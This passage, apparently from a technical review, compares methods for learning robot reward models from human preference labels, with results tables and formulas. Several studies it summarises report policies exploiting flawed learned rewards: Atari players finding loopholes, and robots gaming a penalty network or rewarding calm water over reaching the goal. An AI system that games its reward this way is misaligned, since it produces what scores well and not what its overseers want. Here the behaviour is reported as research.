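The largest dataset also contains less information than its size suggests. All 52,326 labels follow from a single ranking of 324 recordings, which fewer than 2,500 well-chosen comparisons could establish. Between the smallest and largest datasets, the number of labels grew 67-fold but the number of recordings only eightfold. The study is therefore strong evidence against comparing the same kind of behaviour more thoroughly, but much weaker evidence against collecting tens of thousands of labels on new behaviour.

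### Too many inputs, or too few

Some of the failures came from irrelevant inputs to the reward model. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the model also received the joints' angles and speeds and the target's position. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs a few at a time, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This suggests a form of feedback that takes less effort than thousands of comparisons, since a person could list the measurements that don't matter.

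The same remedy didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading measurement there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

A missing input can lower success even more. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot didn't need that information to feed a person, since a policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view of the food succeeded 99% of the time. The reward model needed it to learn what good feeding was.

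The 97% in this test seems to contradict the 60% in the main experiment, where the reward model also received all the relevant information. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is probably due to a larger reward network in this test. The main experiment's network had two layers, of 128 and 64 units. In a separate test of network size, Feeding with 52,326 labels was the only case in which performance rose steadily as the network grew. The appendix also reports how far the robot's practice departed from the recordings, and this figure is identical for the 97% model and a network with three layers of 256 units.

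Feeding may be a partial success for preference labels, because a large dataset and a larger network together nearly closed the gap. Neither was enough alone, and larger networks did worse with only 780 labels. On Reacher, enlarging the network helped at first and then hurt.

In the Itch Scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but it didn't learn to combine them, even with more labels, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input called "scratched", which states whether the robot has just made a proper scratch. They suspect that the model had relied on simpler patterns involving only a few measurements. But programming such an input means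 specifying by hand much of the reward that the labels were supposed to teach.

### When more answers make the robot worse

Extra labels can even do harm. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) used 500 simulated people and a Franka arm to test DemPref, which starts from a demonstration and then asks preference queries. Each person's preferences depended on the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and answered ten queries.

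With all three features, DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's alternative, a neural network that learns the reward without any given features. With one feature missing, DemPref's movements got worse as it received more answers. Suppose a person wants the arm to stay away from the ball, but DemPref has no measure of that distance. If the clip they choose also happens to show the arm higher above the table, DemPref infers that they like height. A few more answers like this strengthen the inference, and the arm moves higher even if the person never cared about height.

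The neural network improved with the same kind of feedback and ended up ahead of the two-feature version of DemPref. The answers therefore contained useful information, but a reward built from the wrong two features couldn't represent it. The test stopped after ten queries, so it doesn't show whether DemPref would have kept getting worse.

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. In one test by Tien and colleagues, a simulated teacher answered inconsistently, and performance fell when they increased the number of labels, even though the share of wrong answers stayed just under 3%. They averaged only a few runs, so the drop may be partly chance. Accuracy on validation pairs did not reveal the problem, since some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

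Skipping pairs in which both recordings were bad also hurt performance, although a teacher that skipped such pairs did little harm in *B-Pref*. A plausible reason is that the *B-Pref* robots kept producing new clips to replace the skipped ones. With a fixed set of recordings, nothing replaces them, so the reward model learns less about how bad behaviours differ.

### Asking about the robot's own mistakes

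People could also label what the robot does after training, including the spinning, much as they label its practice in *PEBBLE*.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, an early study (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), supports the reply. The researchers trained a program to play nine video games, updating the reward model with new labels as it played. They then froze successful reward models and used them to train new players from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new players found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their real scores fell sharply. The researchers found this exploitation persisted only with frozen reward models. When new labels kept arriving, the annotator could rate that behavior as worse soon after it began.

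Tien and colleagues tried the same remedy in an appendix, with less success. After the usual training, they took ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all the original recordings, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. They repeated this 50 times. Even with the smallest set of recordings, each round would have added at least 445 labels, for a total of more than 22,000. The reward model still predicted held-out labels very well, but the robot still performed poorly.

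This is a preliminary experiment, and it differs from *PEBBLE* in ways that may matter. *PEBBLE* compares short clips, so each label gives more information about which moments were good. It also starts collecting labels early in training, before the policy has learned to exploit a wrong reward. Tien and colleagues started with a reward model that was already wrong and adjusted it gradually, using a dataset that still contained the original recordings. *PEBBLE*'s results on six manipulation tasks are stronger evidence that labelling new behaviour can work, but the appendix shows that it sometimes fails.

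Another idea is to discourage the robot from behaving in unfamiliar ways. Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the robot's practice from the recordings and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the two differed. The results got worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty network as well.

### Rare examples that expose the wrong goal

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied a case in which the recordings contain only a little evidence against the wrong goal. Their tasks use small grid worlds, not robot arms. In one task, the agent carries a glass of water past lava to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. Since the agent usually stops at the goal, calm water is a good sign of success in the recordings. A reward model may therefore learn to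 reward calm water instead of reaching the goal, and the agent can then earn reward by stopping anywhere.

In their remedy, IMPEC, people build a ranked list of recordings. The computer chooses the recording whose place in the list is expected to reveal most about the reward, and a person compares it with a few others until its place is clear. About five comparisons can place a recording in a list of 30. The computer then infers the remaining labels. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

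On the lava task, IMPEC scored 17.7 on average, while ordinary preference learning scored 8.7 with the same number of answers. The ordinary method's results varied greatly because some runs learned the right goal and others the wrong one. IMPEC did better on average on most of the six tasks, but the evidence is weak with only five runs each, and every method did badly on the task of going to a particular door. Chen and colleagues also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to wrong answers, as one would expect, since its logic spreads each mistake to other pairs.

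When Chen and colleagues gave the ordinary method more labels, some runs still failed with 900, but with 1,500 the results became as consistent as IMPEC's. The ordinary method therefore needed about five times as many human answers as IMPEC, which used 150 labeled pairs at the start and another 150 answers to rank recordings. Chen and colleagues describe the difference as ten times as much data because they count only the initial 150 pairs.

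More labels worked here because some of the extra pairs must have been ones where the wrong goal and the right one favor different recordings. If 1% of pairs are like this, a random set of 150 has a 22% chance of containing none of them, since $0.99^{150} \approx 0.22$. For 1,500 pairs, the chance is practically zero. If no recording shows the difference, as was nearly the case with the spoon behind the head, the chance stays at 100% however many pairs a person labels.

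The same point applies to demonstrations. In *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for teaching robots personal preferences, showing the robot more varied scene layouts helped more than simply adding demonstrations.

### When there is no success to compare

Labels also can't help much if the robot never does anything worth preferring. Ibarz and colleagues tested up to 6,800 labels, with and without demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the program made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye at any number of labels, and extra labels brought no benefit in Hero. In these games, a beginner has to explore for a long time before finding rewards.

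In the game Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level, and a fifth of the recordings, usually one play of the game, made a clear difference. But in most of the other games demonstrations added little, and in Enduro, a racing game, the expert played so poorly that the demonstrations did harm.

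Some annotators tried to guide exploration by preferring clips in which the player headed in a promising direction. Their labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the player kept repeating a movement that earned reward from the learned model but led nowhere.

The study is from 2018 and concerns video games, but manipulation has the same problem. Fu and colleagues found that the robot never got a ball into the hoop on its own. A demonstration may replace a great many labels in such a task, but very few when the robot soon succeeds by accident.

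### Where volume helps

The table sorts the cases by what held the robot back.

| What was lacking | Example | Effect of more labels | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of varied behaviour | Drawer Open, offline | Large gain | Nothing else needed |
| Enough pairs that expose a wrong goal | Lava grid world | Slow gain | Choosing and ranking recordings |
| Capacity to use a large dataset | Feeding | Partial gain | Probably a larger reward network |
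| Inputs free of irrelevant measurements | Reacher | Almost none | Removing those measurements |
| A relevant feature | Bowl, table and ball | Worse behaviour | Learning the reward without fixed features |
| A way to combine measurements | Itch Scratching | Almost none | The ready-made "scratched" input |
| Any successful behaviour | Montezuma's Revenge | None | Demonstrations |

An owner may not know which row applies, and can't tell from accuracy on held-out labels, because the reward model used to train the spinning arm was 97% accurate. A better check is to train a policy after a modest number of labels and watch what it does. If the robot earns a high learned reward for something the owner dislikes, labelling that new behaviour is more useful than labelling more of the old recordings. If the new labels don't help either, the reward model probably lacks an input it needs or can't combine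 the ones it has.

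## Whether a different objective gets more from the same feedback

In the Itch Scratching task, the robot learned almost nothing from 52,326 labels because the reward model couldn't combine the measurements it already had. When the feedback isn't the obstacle, researchers can keep the same feedback and change the training objective. Tian and colleagues did this with RAPL and 150 rankings, although RAPL also used expert videos that the direct preference reward lacked. A fair test gives every method the same labels and demonstrations, and few studies do this throughout.

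### Summed reward or regret

Most preference methods assume that people favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it grasps a drawer handle, and the gripper starts five steps away. In one clip the gripper moves two steps towards the handle, and in another it moves two steps away from it. Both clips sum to −2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people choose at random, but almost anyone would pick the first.

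Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare *regret*, which is how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the summed reward and $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state $s$. In the example, $V^*$ is −5 at the start. The first clip ends three steps from the handle, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. With negative regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance.

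The two models can also predict opposite preferences between clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip ends before the impact, so it contains no penalty and has the higher sum of rewards. The second has lower regret because the driver did as well as possible from a bad start.

When results depend on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. In the bag-of-chips example, where the robot chooses between the risky edge grip and the safe middle one, a person who judges by regret would prefer the edge grip whenever it is the better bet, even in a clip where the bag falls. One such answer can therefore settle a question that took about 200 noisy answers under summed reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that real people can judge either the decision or the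 outcome, depending on how the researcher trains them and words the question.

They also prove that unlimited answers based on regret always determine a reward with the same best policies as the true reward. Answers based on summed reward don't always do this, partly because they can't reveal a constant bonus per step.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid 1 or 2 for each step depending on the road. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model fit held-out answers better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers well, since the regret model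 typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%.

With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 labels or more, both always led to nearly optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a van moving at random without those data.

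$V^*$ is harder to estimate for a robot arm than for a van on a grid. It depends on the reward being learned, so each new guess at the reward changes the best policy. Knox and colleagues avoid solving the task again for every guess by computing in advance what a set of policies would encounter, then using the best policy in that set to approximate the optimal one. Such a set may cover a real arm's movements badly even if it works well on a small grid.

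### Which policy made the clip

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) applies regret to manipulation without fitting a reward model. It builds on Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a 2023 method that directly adjusts the policy to make preferred actions more likely. CPL calculates regret as if the robot would act perfectly after each recorded action.

Suppose the best policy expects a total reward of 20 from some state. A clumsy policy makes the right reach towards a handle but then fumbles, and collects only 12 on average. CPL assigns the reach a regret of 0, because a perfect robot could still have collected 20 from there. Cho and colleagues' method, PPL, assigns it a regret of 8. It records which policy produced each clip, so that it doesn't mistake clumsiness for bad luck. For a policy $\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$, they prove that

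$$-\text{regret}(s,a) = \alpha\left[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar{D}(\pi, \pi^*)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed weight and $\bar{D}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from $\pi^*$ in the steps that follow. Training puts the robot's own policy in the place of $\pi^*$. It raises the probability of actions in preferred clips and draws the policy towards the one that made them, and does the reverse for rejected clips.

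Recording the policy takes no human effort when the robot produced the clips itself. This may be impossible for older clips, so Cho and colleagues also tried assuming that each clip came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. Performance dropped slightly when all the clips came from policies of similar skill and much more when their skill varied.

In tests on six Meta-World tasks with four sets of recordings and labels, PPL succeeded on average 17 to 26 percentage points more often than CPL and 3 to 8 points more often than a method that fits an ordinary summed-reward model. Much of the lead over the summed-reward method came from one task, Bin Picking, and that method did better than PPL on Door Open with all four sets. The simulated teacher also chose clips by estimated regret, which assumes that people judge this way.

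On the data published with CPL, PPL's advantage almost disappeared. It averaged about 1 point more than CPL when Cho and colleagues ran both, but 2 to 5 points less than CPL's published results. When the robot practised and received new labels as it went, PPL did about as well as PEBBLE with the same number of labels, while using far smaller networks. The case that regret describes people's preferences is therefore stronger than the case that using it saves labels in manipulation.

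### Which moments count

Even the right model of preferences doesn't solve credit assignment. A reward of 0.02 on each of 50 steps adds up to the same total as a reward of 1 at the decisive step alone, so the two fit the label equally well. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied Box Close, a Meta-World task in which the arm puts a lid on a box. They found that a standard reward model gave nearly every step within a clip the same score, although the true reward varied considerably.

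Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), uses one expert demonstration to decide which steps matter. DemPref also started from a demonstration, but used it to tilt the odds between possible rewards. SPW takes each step of a labelled clip and finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration. If $d_t$ is the distance between the two, the weight of step $t$ in a clip of $H$ steps is

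$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{H} e^{-d_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. The clip's total becomes $\sum_t w_t\, \hat r(s_t,a_t)$, with $\hat r$ the learned reward, and the rest of the training stays the same.

For a clip of three steps at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the demonstration, the weights are 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04 when $\tau = 0.7$, the value that worked best. The label therefore changes the reward of the first step about 17 times as much as that of the third. When $\tau$ is very large, the weights are effectively equal and SPW becomes the standard method.

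The weights measure how closely each part of a clip resembles the demonstration, but not whether that part went well. When a clip is rejected, training lowers the reward most at the moment that best matches the demonstration. If the arm grasps the lid correctly and then drops it, the reward may fall most for the grasp, and preferred clips with a similar grasp have to offset this.

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks, using fixed recordings and the same policy-training algorithm for every method. The table gives percentage success rates over five runs, with standard deviations for SPW. The "best other" columns show the strongest of the other preference-based methods. These methods include LiRE, which uses ranked lists; OPRL, which uses disagreement sampling; and D-REX, which here adds artificial labels ranking the demonstration above ordinary clips.

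| Task | Standard, 100 labels | Best other, 100 | SPW, 100 | Standard, 200 labels | Best other, 200 | SPW, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Unplug Side | 32.8 | LiRE 34.8 | 45.2 ± 15.4 | 28.4 | LiRE 39.6 | 63.2 ± 14.6 |
| Box Close | 1.6 | LiRE 16.8 | 46.8 ± 14.9 | 2.0 | LiRE 25.6 | 41.2 ± 15.5 |
| Sweep | 40.4 | D-REX 48.0 | 50.0 ± 16.5 | 23.2 | OPRL 52.8 | 74.8 ± 11.6 |
| Sweep Into | 32.4 | D-REX 58.0 | 57.6 ± 12.6 | 24.8 | LiRE 56.0 | 64.4 ± 16.5 |
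| Handle Pull Side | 30.0 | LiRE 61.2 | 53.2 ± 10.8 | 27.4 | LiRE 65.4 | 59.0 ± 6.0 |
| Dial Turn | 34.0 | D-REX 45.2 | 46.4 ± 6.4 | 44.0 | LiRE 50.4 | 48.4 ± 5.9 |
| Drawer Open | 92.4 | D-REX 96.4 | 99.2 ± 1.2 | 94.8 | D-REX 93.6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Lever Pull | 98.0 | OPRL 98.8 | 98.4 ± 1.5 | 95.2 | OPRL 95.8 | 98.4 ± 2.6 |

The difference is clearest on Box Close, where the standard model reached 1.6% with 100 labels and 2.0% with 200, while SPW reached 46.8% and 41.2%. Averaged over all eight tasks, the standard model fell from 45% to 42% when the labels doubled, while SPW rose from 62% to 69%.

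LiRE used no demonstration, yet it beat SPW on Handle Pull Side with both label budgets and on Dial Turn with 200 labels. On Lever Pull and Drawer Open, the standard model was already close to perfect, so SPW had little room to improve on it. Results also varied so much between runs that some of SPW's leads may be due to chance, such as its 12-point lead over the standard model on Peg Unplug Side with 100 labels.

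SPW also had a demonstration that the standard model, LiRE and OPRL lacked, so those comparisons change the feedback along with the objective. Gao and colleagues adapted three methods that received the same demonstration and the same labels, which makes for a fairer test:

- Cloning the demonstration before learning from preferences averaged about 41% with either budget.
- Training the reward model on similarity to the demonstration and then refining it with labels averaged 30% and 31%.
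- D-REX averaged 47% and 45%.

All three fell well short of SPW's 62% and 69%. The second method did worse than the standard model, which had no demonstration. Learning from demonstrations first and labels afterwards had also done badly against LEOPARD. These older methods might do better with more tuning, since Gao and colleagues had to adapt them to fixed recordings.

An even narrower test kept SPW's weights and changed only how they were used in training. It added a second loss that pushed each step's reward towards its weighted share of the clip's total. On Sweep with 200 labels, this version succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 75% for SPW. Gao and colleagues suggest that the second loss conflicts with the preference loss.

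A comparison with SEABO tests whether the demonstration alone would have been enough. SEABO rewards each step for its closeness to the nearest expert step and uses no preferences. It reached 54% on Sweep, slightly more than SPW with 100 labels, but 12% or less on five other tasks. On Box Close, it succeeded 0.4% of the time, so neither similarity nor 100 labels worked there alone, but SPW's combination of the two did. Cloning the demonstration also did better than SEABO on that task, at 17.6%.

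Gao and colleagues also collected 200 human labels for each of two tasks. SPW succeeded 56% of the time on Box Close and 70% on Sweep Into, while D-REX reached 2% and 40%. The annotators were experienced, and they compared clips from policies of different skill, which are probably easier to judge than clips chosen at random.

### Which labels to trust

Some objectives waste feedback by treating every label as equally reliable. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side and uses each to select labels for the next. The second model trains on the 60% of pairs in a batch with the smallest losses under the first. The second is used in the same way to select pairs for the third, and the third for the first. A pair is probably kept if the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 90%, which is a loss of 0.11, and probably dropped if the probability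 is 20%, which is a loss of 1.6.

Three models work better than one because a model that selects its own labels tends to reinforce its own errors. On Hammer, a nail-driving task, self-selection beat *PEBBLE* but did worse than selection by a neighbouring model.

TREND also uses one to three demonstrations. The robot first learns to imitate them, which replaces the exploration *PEBBLE* begins with. It keeps training on them while it practises, so the policy has some examples that wrong labels can't affect.

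Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher that reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers. With 40% reversed, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time, using one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. They gave the same demonstrations to *PEBBLE* and to RIME, an earlier method for handling wrong labels. At the 40% error rate, TREND beat both by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer. It also beat cloning from the demonstrations alone at every error rate.

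On Button Press, Huang and colleagues tested filtering and a demonstration separately and together. With 40% of labels wrong, *PEBBLE* failed completely. Filtering raised success to about 40%, and filtering with one demonstration raised it to about 90%. With a demonstration but no filtering, *PEBBLE* no longer failed completely but still didn't learn the task well. Both additions therefore mattered, and the improvement over *PEBBLE* with a demonstration came from using the same feedback differently.

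On Hammer, filtering raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. This increased the information in each label roughly tenfold, from 0.03 bits to about 0.28.

The filter can discard useful labels, though, because a surprising label may be correct and show something the model has not yet learned. It also works best on random mistakes, the kind Huang and colleagues simulated. If most people misjudge the same kind of clip, all three models will learn the error and keep the labels that match it.

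A more realistic test used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 vision-language model, which mislabelled 36% of the pairs on Drawer Open. The robot succeeded about 20% of the time when trained on all of these labels, about 40% with a demonstration added, and about 90% with TREND. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the labels were wrong, which is no better than guessing, and every method struggled. No objective can learn preferences from random labels, though newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

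### Progress and comparisons together

Progress targets don't fit failed attempts, but comparisons do, since anyone can see that a robot still holding a cup has done better than one that dropped it. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, therefore train one model on both progress and comparisons. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}.$$

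The model receives a task description and two videos of eight frames each. It predicts progress and success at every frame of the first video, and which video shows the task done better. If it predicts a 70% chance that a successful attempt is better than a failed one, the preference loss is $-\ln 0.7$, or about 0.36. Computing this loss doesn't require a progress score for the failed attempt.

The computer generates the comparisons, so people don't answer any new preference queries. It pairs a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, it pairs videos of two different tasks and prefers the one that matches the description, and it plays part of a successful video backwards and ranks the reversed clip below the original. The first method still requires someone or something to have recorded which attempts failed.

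A separate output makes the comparison, so the preference loss can improve the progress scores only through the network that both outputs share, mainly by changing its representation.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions with and without the preference loss and tested them on 976 recordings from new scenes. In the table, "rise over time" measures how steadily the score rises during a successful video. "Ranking" is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

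| Training | Rise over time | Ranking | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, no failed recordings | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score rises from 0.31 to 0.54 between the first two rows, which use the same recordings. Adding recordings of failed attempts raises it to 0.64. The scores in the first column barely change, which supports Liang, Lin and colleagues' objection to that test.

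The objective made less difference when Robometer was compared with RoboReward. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer scored 0.55 for ranking, against 0.50 for the better of two RoboReward models. Training on its own collection of more than a million recordings raised Robometer's score to 0.64, so the extra data helped more than the new method did. RoboReward already learned from artificial failures, so learning from comparisons may have had less to add.

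Better ranking also helped robots learn. On two simulated tasks, policies trained with the full model needed less practice than those trained with either reduced version. On a real arm, practice with Robometer's reward raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. With 20 trials each, the gap between the two rewards on the first task could be due to chance. The real-arm tests also don't separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data.

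### Asking about named qualities

In the toast task, Torne and colleagues asked people about several qualities of each pair of attempts. They keep the answers apart with a reward model that scores a trajectory $\tau$ for one named quality $l_k$ at a time. For each pair, their method, Freeform Preference Learning, minimises

$$L = -\sum_k \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_k^{+} \mid l_k) - r(\tau_k^{-} \mid l_k)\big),$$

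where $\tau_k^{+}$ is the trajectory that the person preferred on quality $k$, $\tau_k^{-}$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. With a single overall score, opposite answers about speed and hygiene would pull the same number in opposite directions.

The policy then learns to copy all the recorded behaviour, good and bad, with the scores for each quality included in its instructions. A recording of the robot dropping a slice of toast, for example, shows the policy what a low plating score means. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for high scores.

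The table gives success rates in per cent on a real arm, with 20 trials per method and task. Filtered cloning copies the demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts. The single-preference method trains its policy the same way as Freeform Preference Learning, but from labels for overall quality.

| Task | Filtered cloning | Single preference, similar number of labels | Freeform |
|---|---|---|---|
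| Set up table | 65 | 77 | 94 |
| Plate toast | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Fold shorts | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Place cube in bowl | 29 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | 37 | 34 | 75 |

Torne and colleagues report that Freeform Preference Learning improved on filtered cloning by 38 percentage points. But filtered cloning uses no preference labels, so this gap can't show whether the objective gets more from the same feedback. The single-preference method is a closer comparison, and the gap there is 41 points. The two methods used similar numbers of labels except on the shorts task, where matching them would have taken too much of the annotators' time.

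The cube task, in which the robot has to put the cube in whichever of three bowls the operator names, inflates both gaps because a label for overall quality can't indicate that the target has changed. Without this task, the lead falls to 33 points over filtered cloning and 34 over single preferences.

The same number of labels can also carry different amounts of information. An annotator who marks one attempt as faster and the other as cleaner gives more information than one who only picks the better attempt. The gain on the real arm could therefore come from these richer labels, from the way the policy uses them, or from both.

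Two simulated tasks help separate the explanations. In the first, the robot had to put bread and a can into the right containers, in the right order, without dropping them. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 84% of the time with 350 labels, compared with 79% for single preferences with the same number of labels, a difference within the margin of error. Success fell to 18% when Torne and colleagues took the reward model trained on the richer labels, averaged its scores, and used the average to decide how strongly the policy should copy each trajectory. On this task, how the policy was trained mattered far more than how rich the labels were.

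In the second task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recordings showed fast placements only on the left. Freeform Preference Learning combined speed with right-hand placement and took about 253 steps, compared with 392 for single preferences and 334 for the averaged scores. To do this, the robot needed both the separate labels and a policy that could use them separately.

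The averaged version merged the scores and also trained the policy differently. A cleaner test would write the single averaged score into the policy's instructions and change nothing else. Torne and colleagues didn't run that test, so it is unknown how much of the gain on the real arm comes from the objective.
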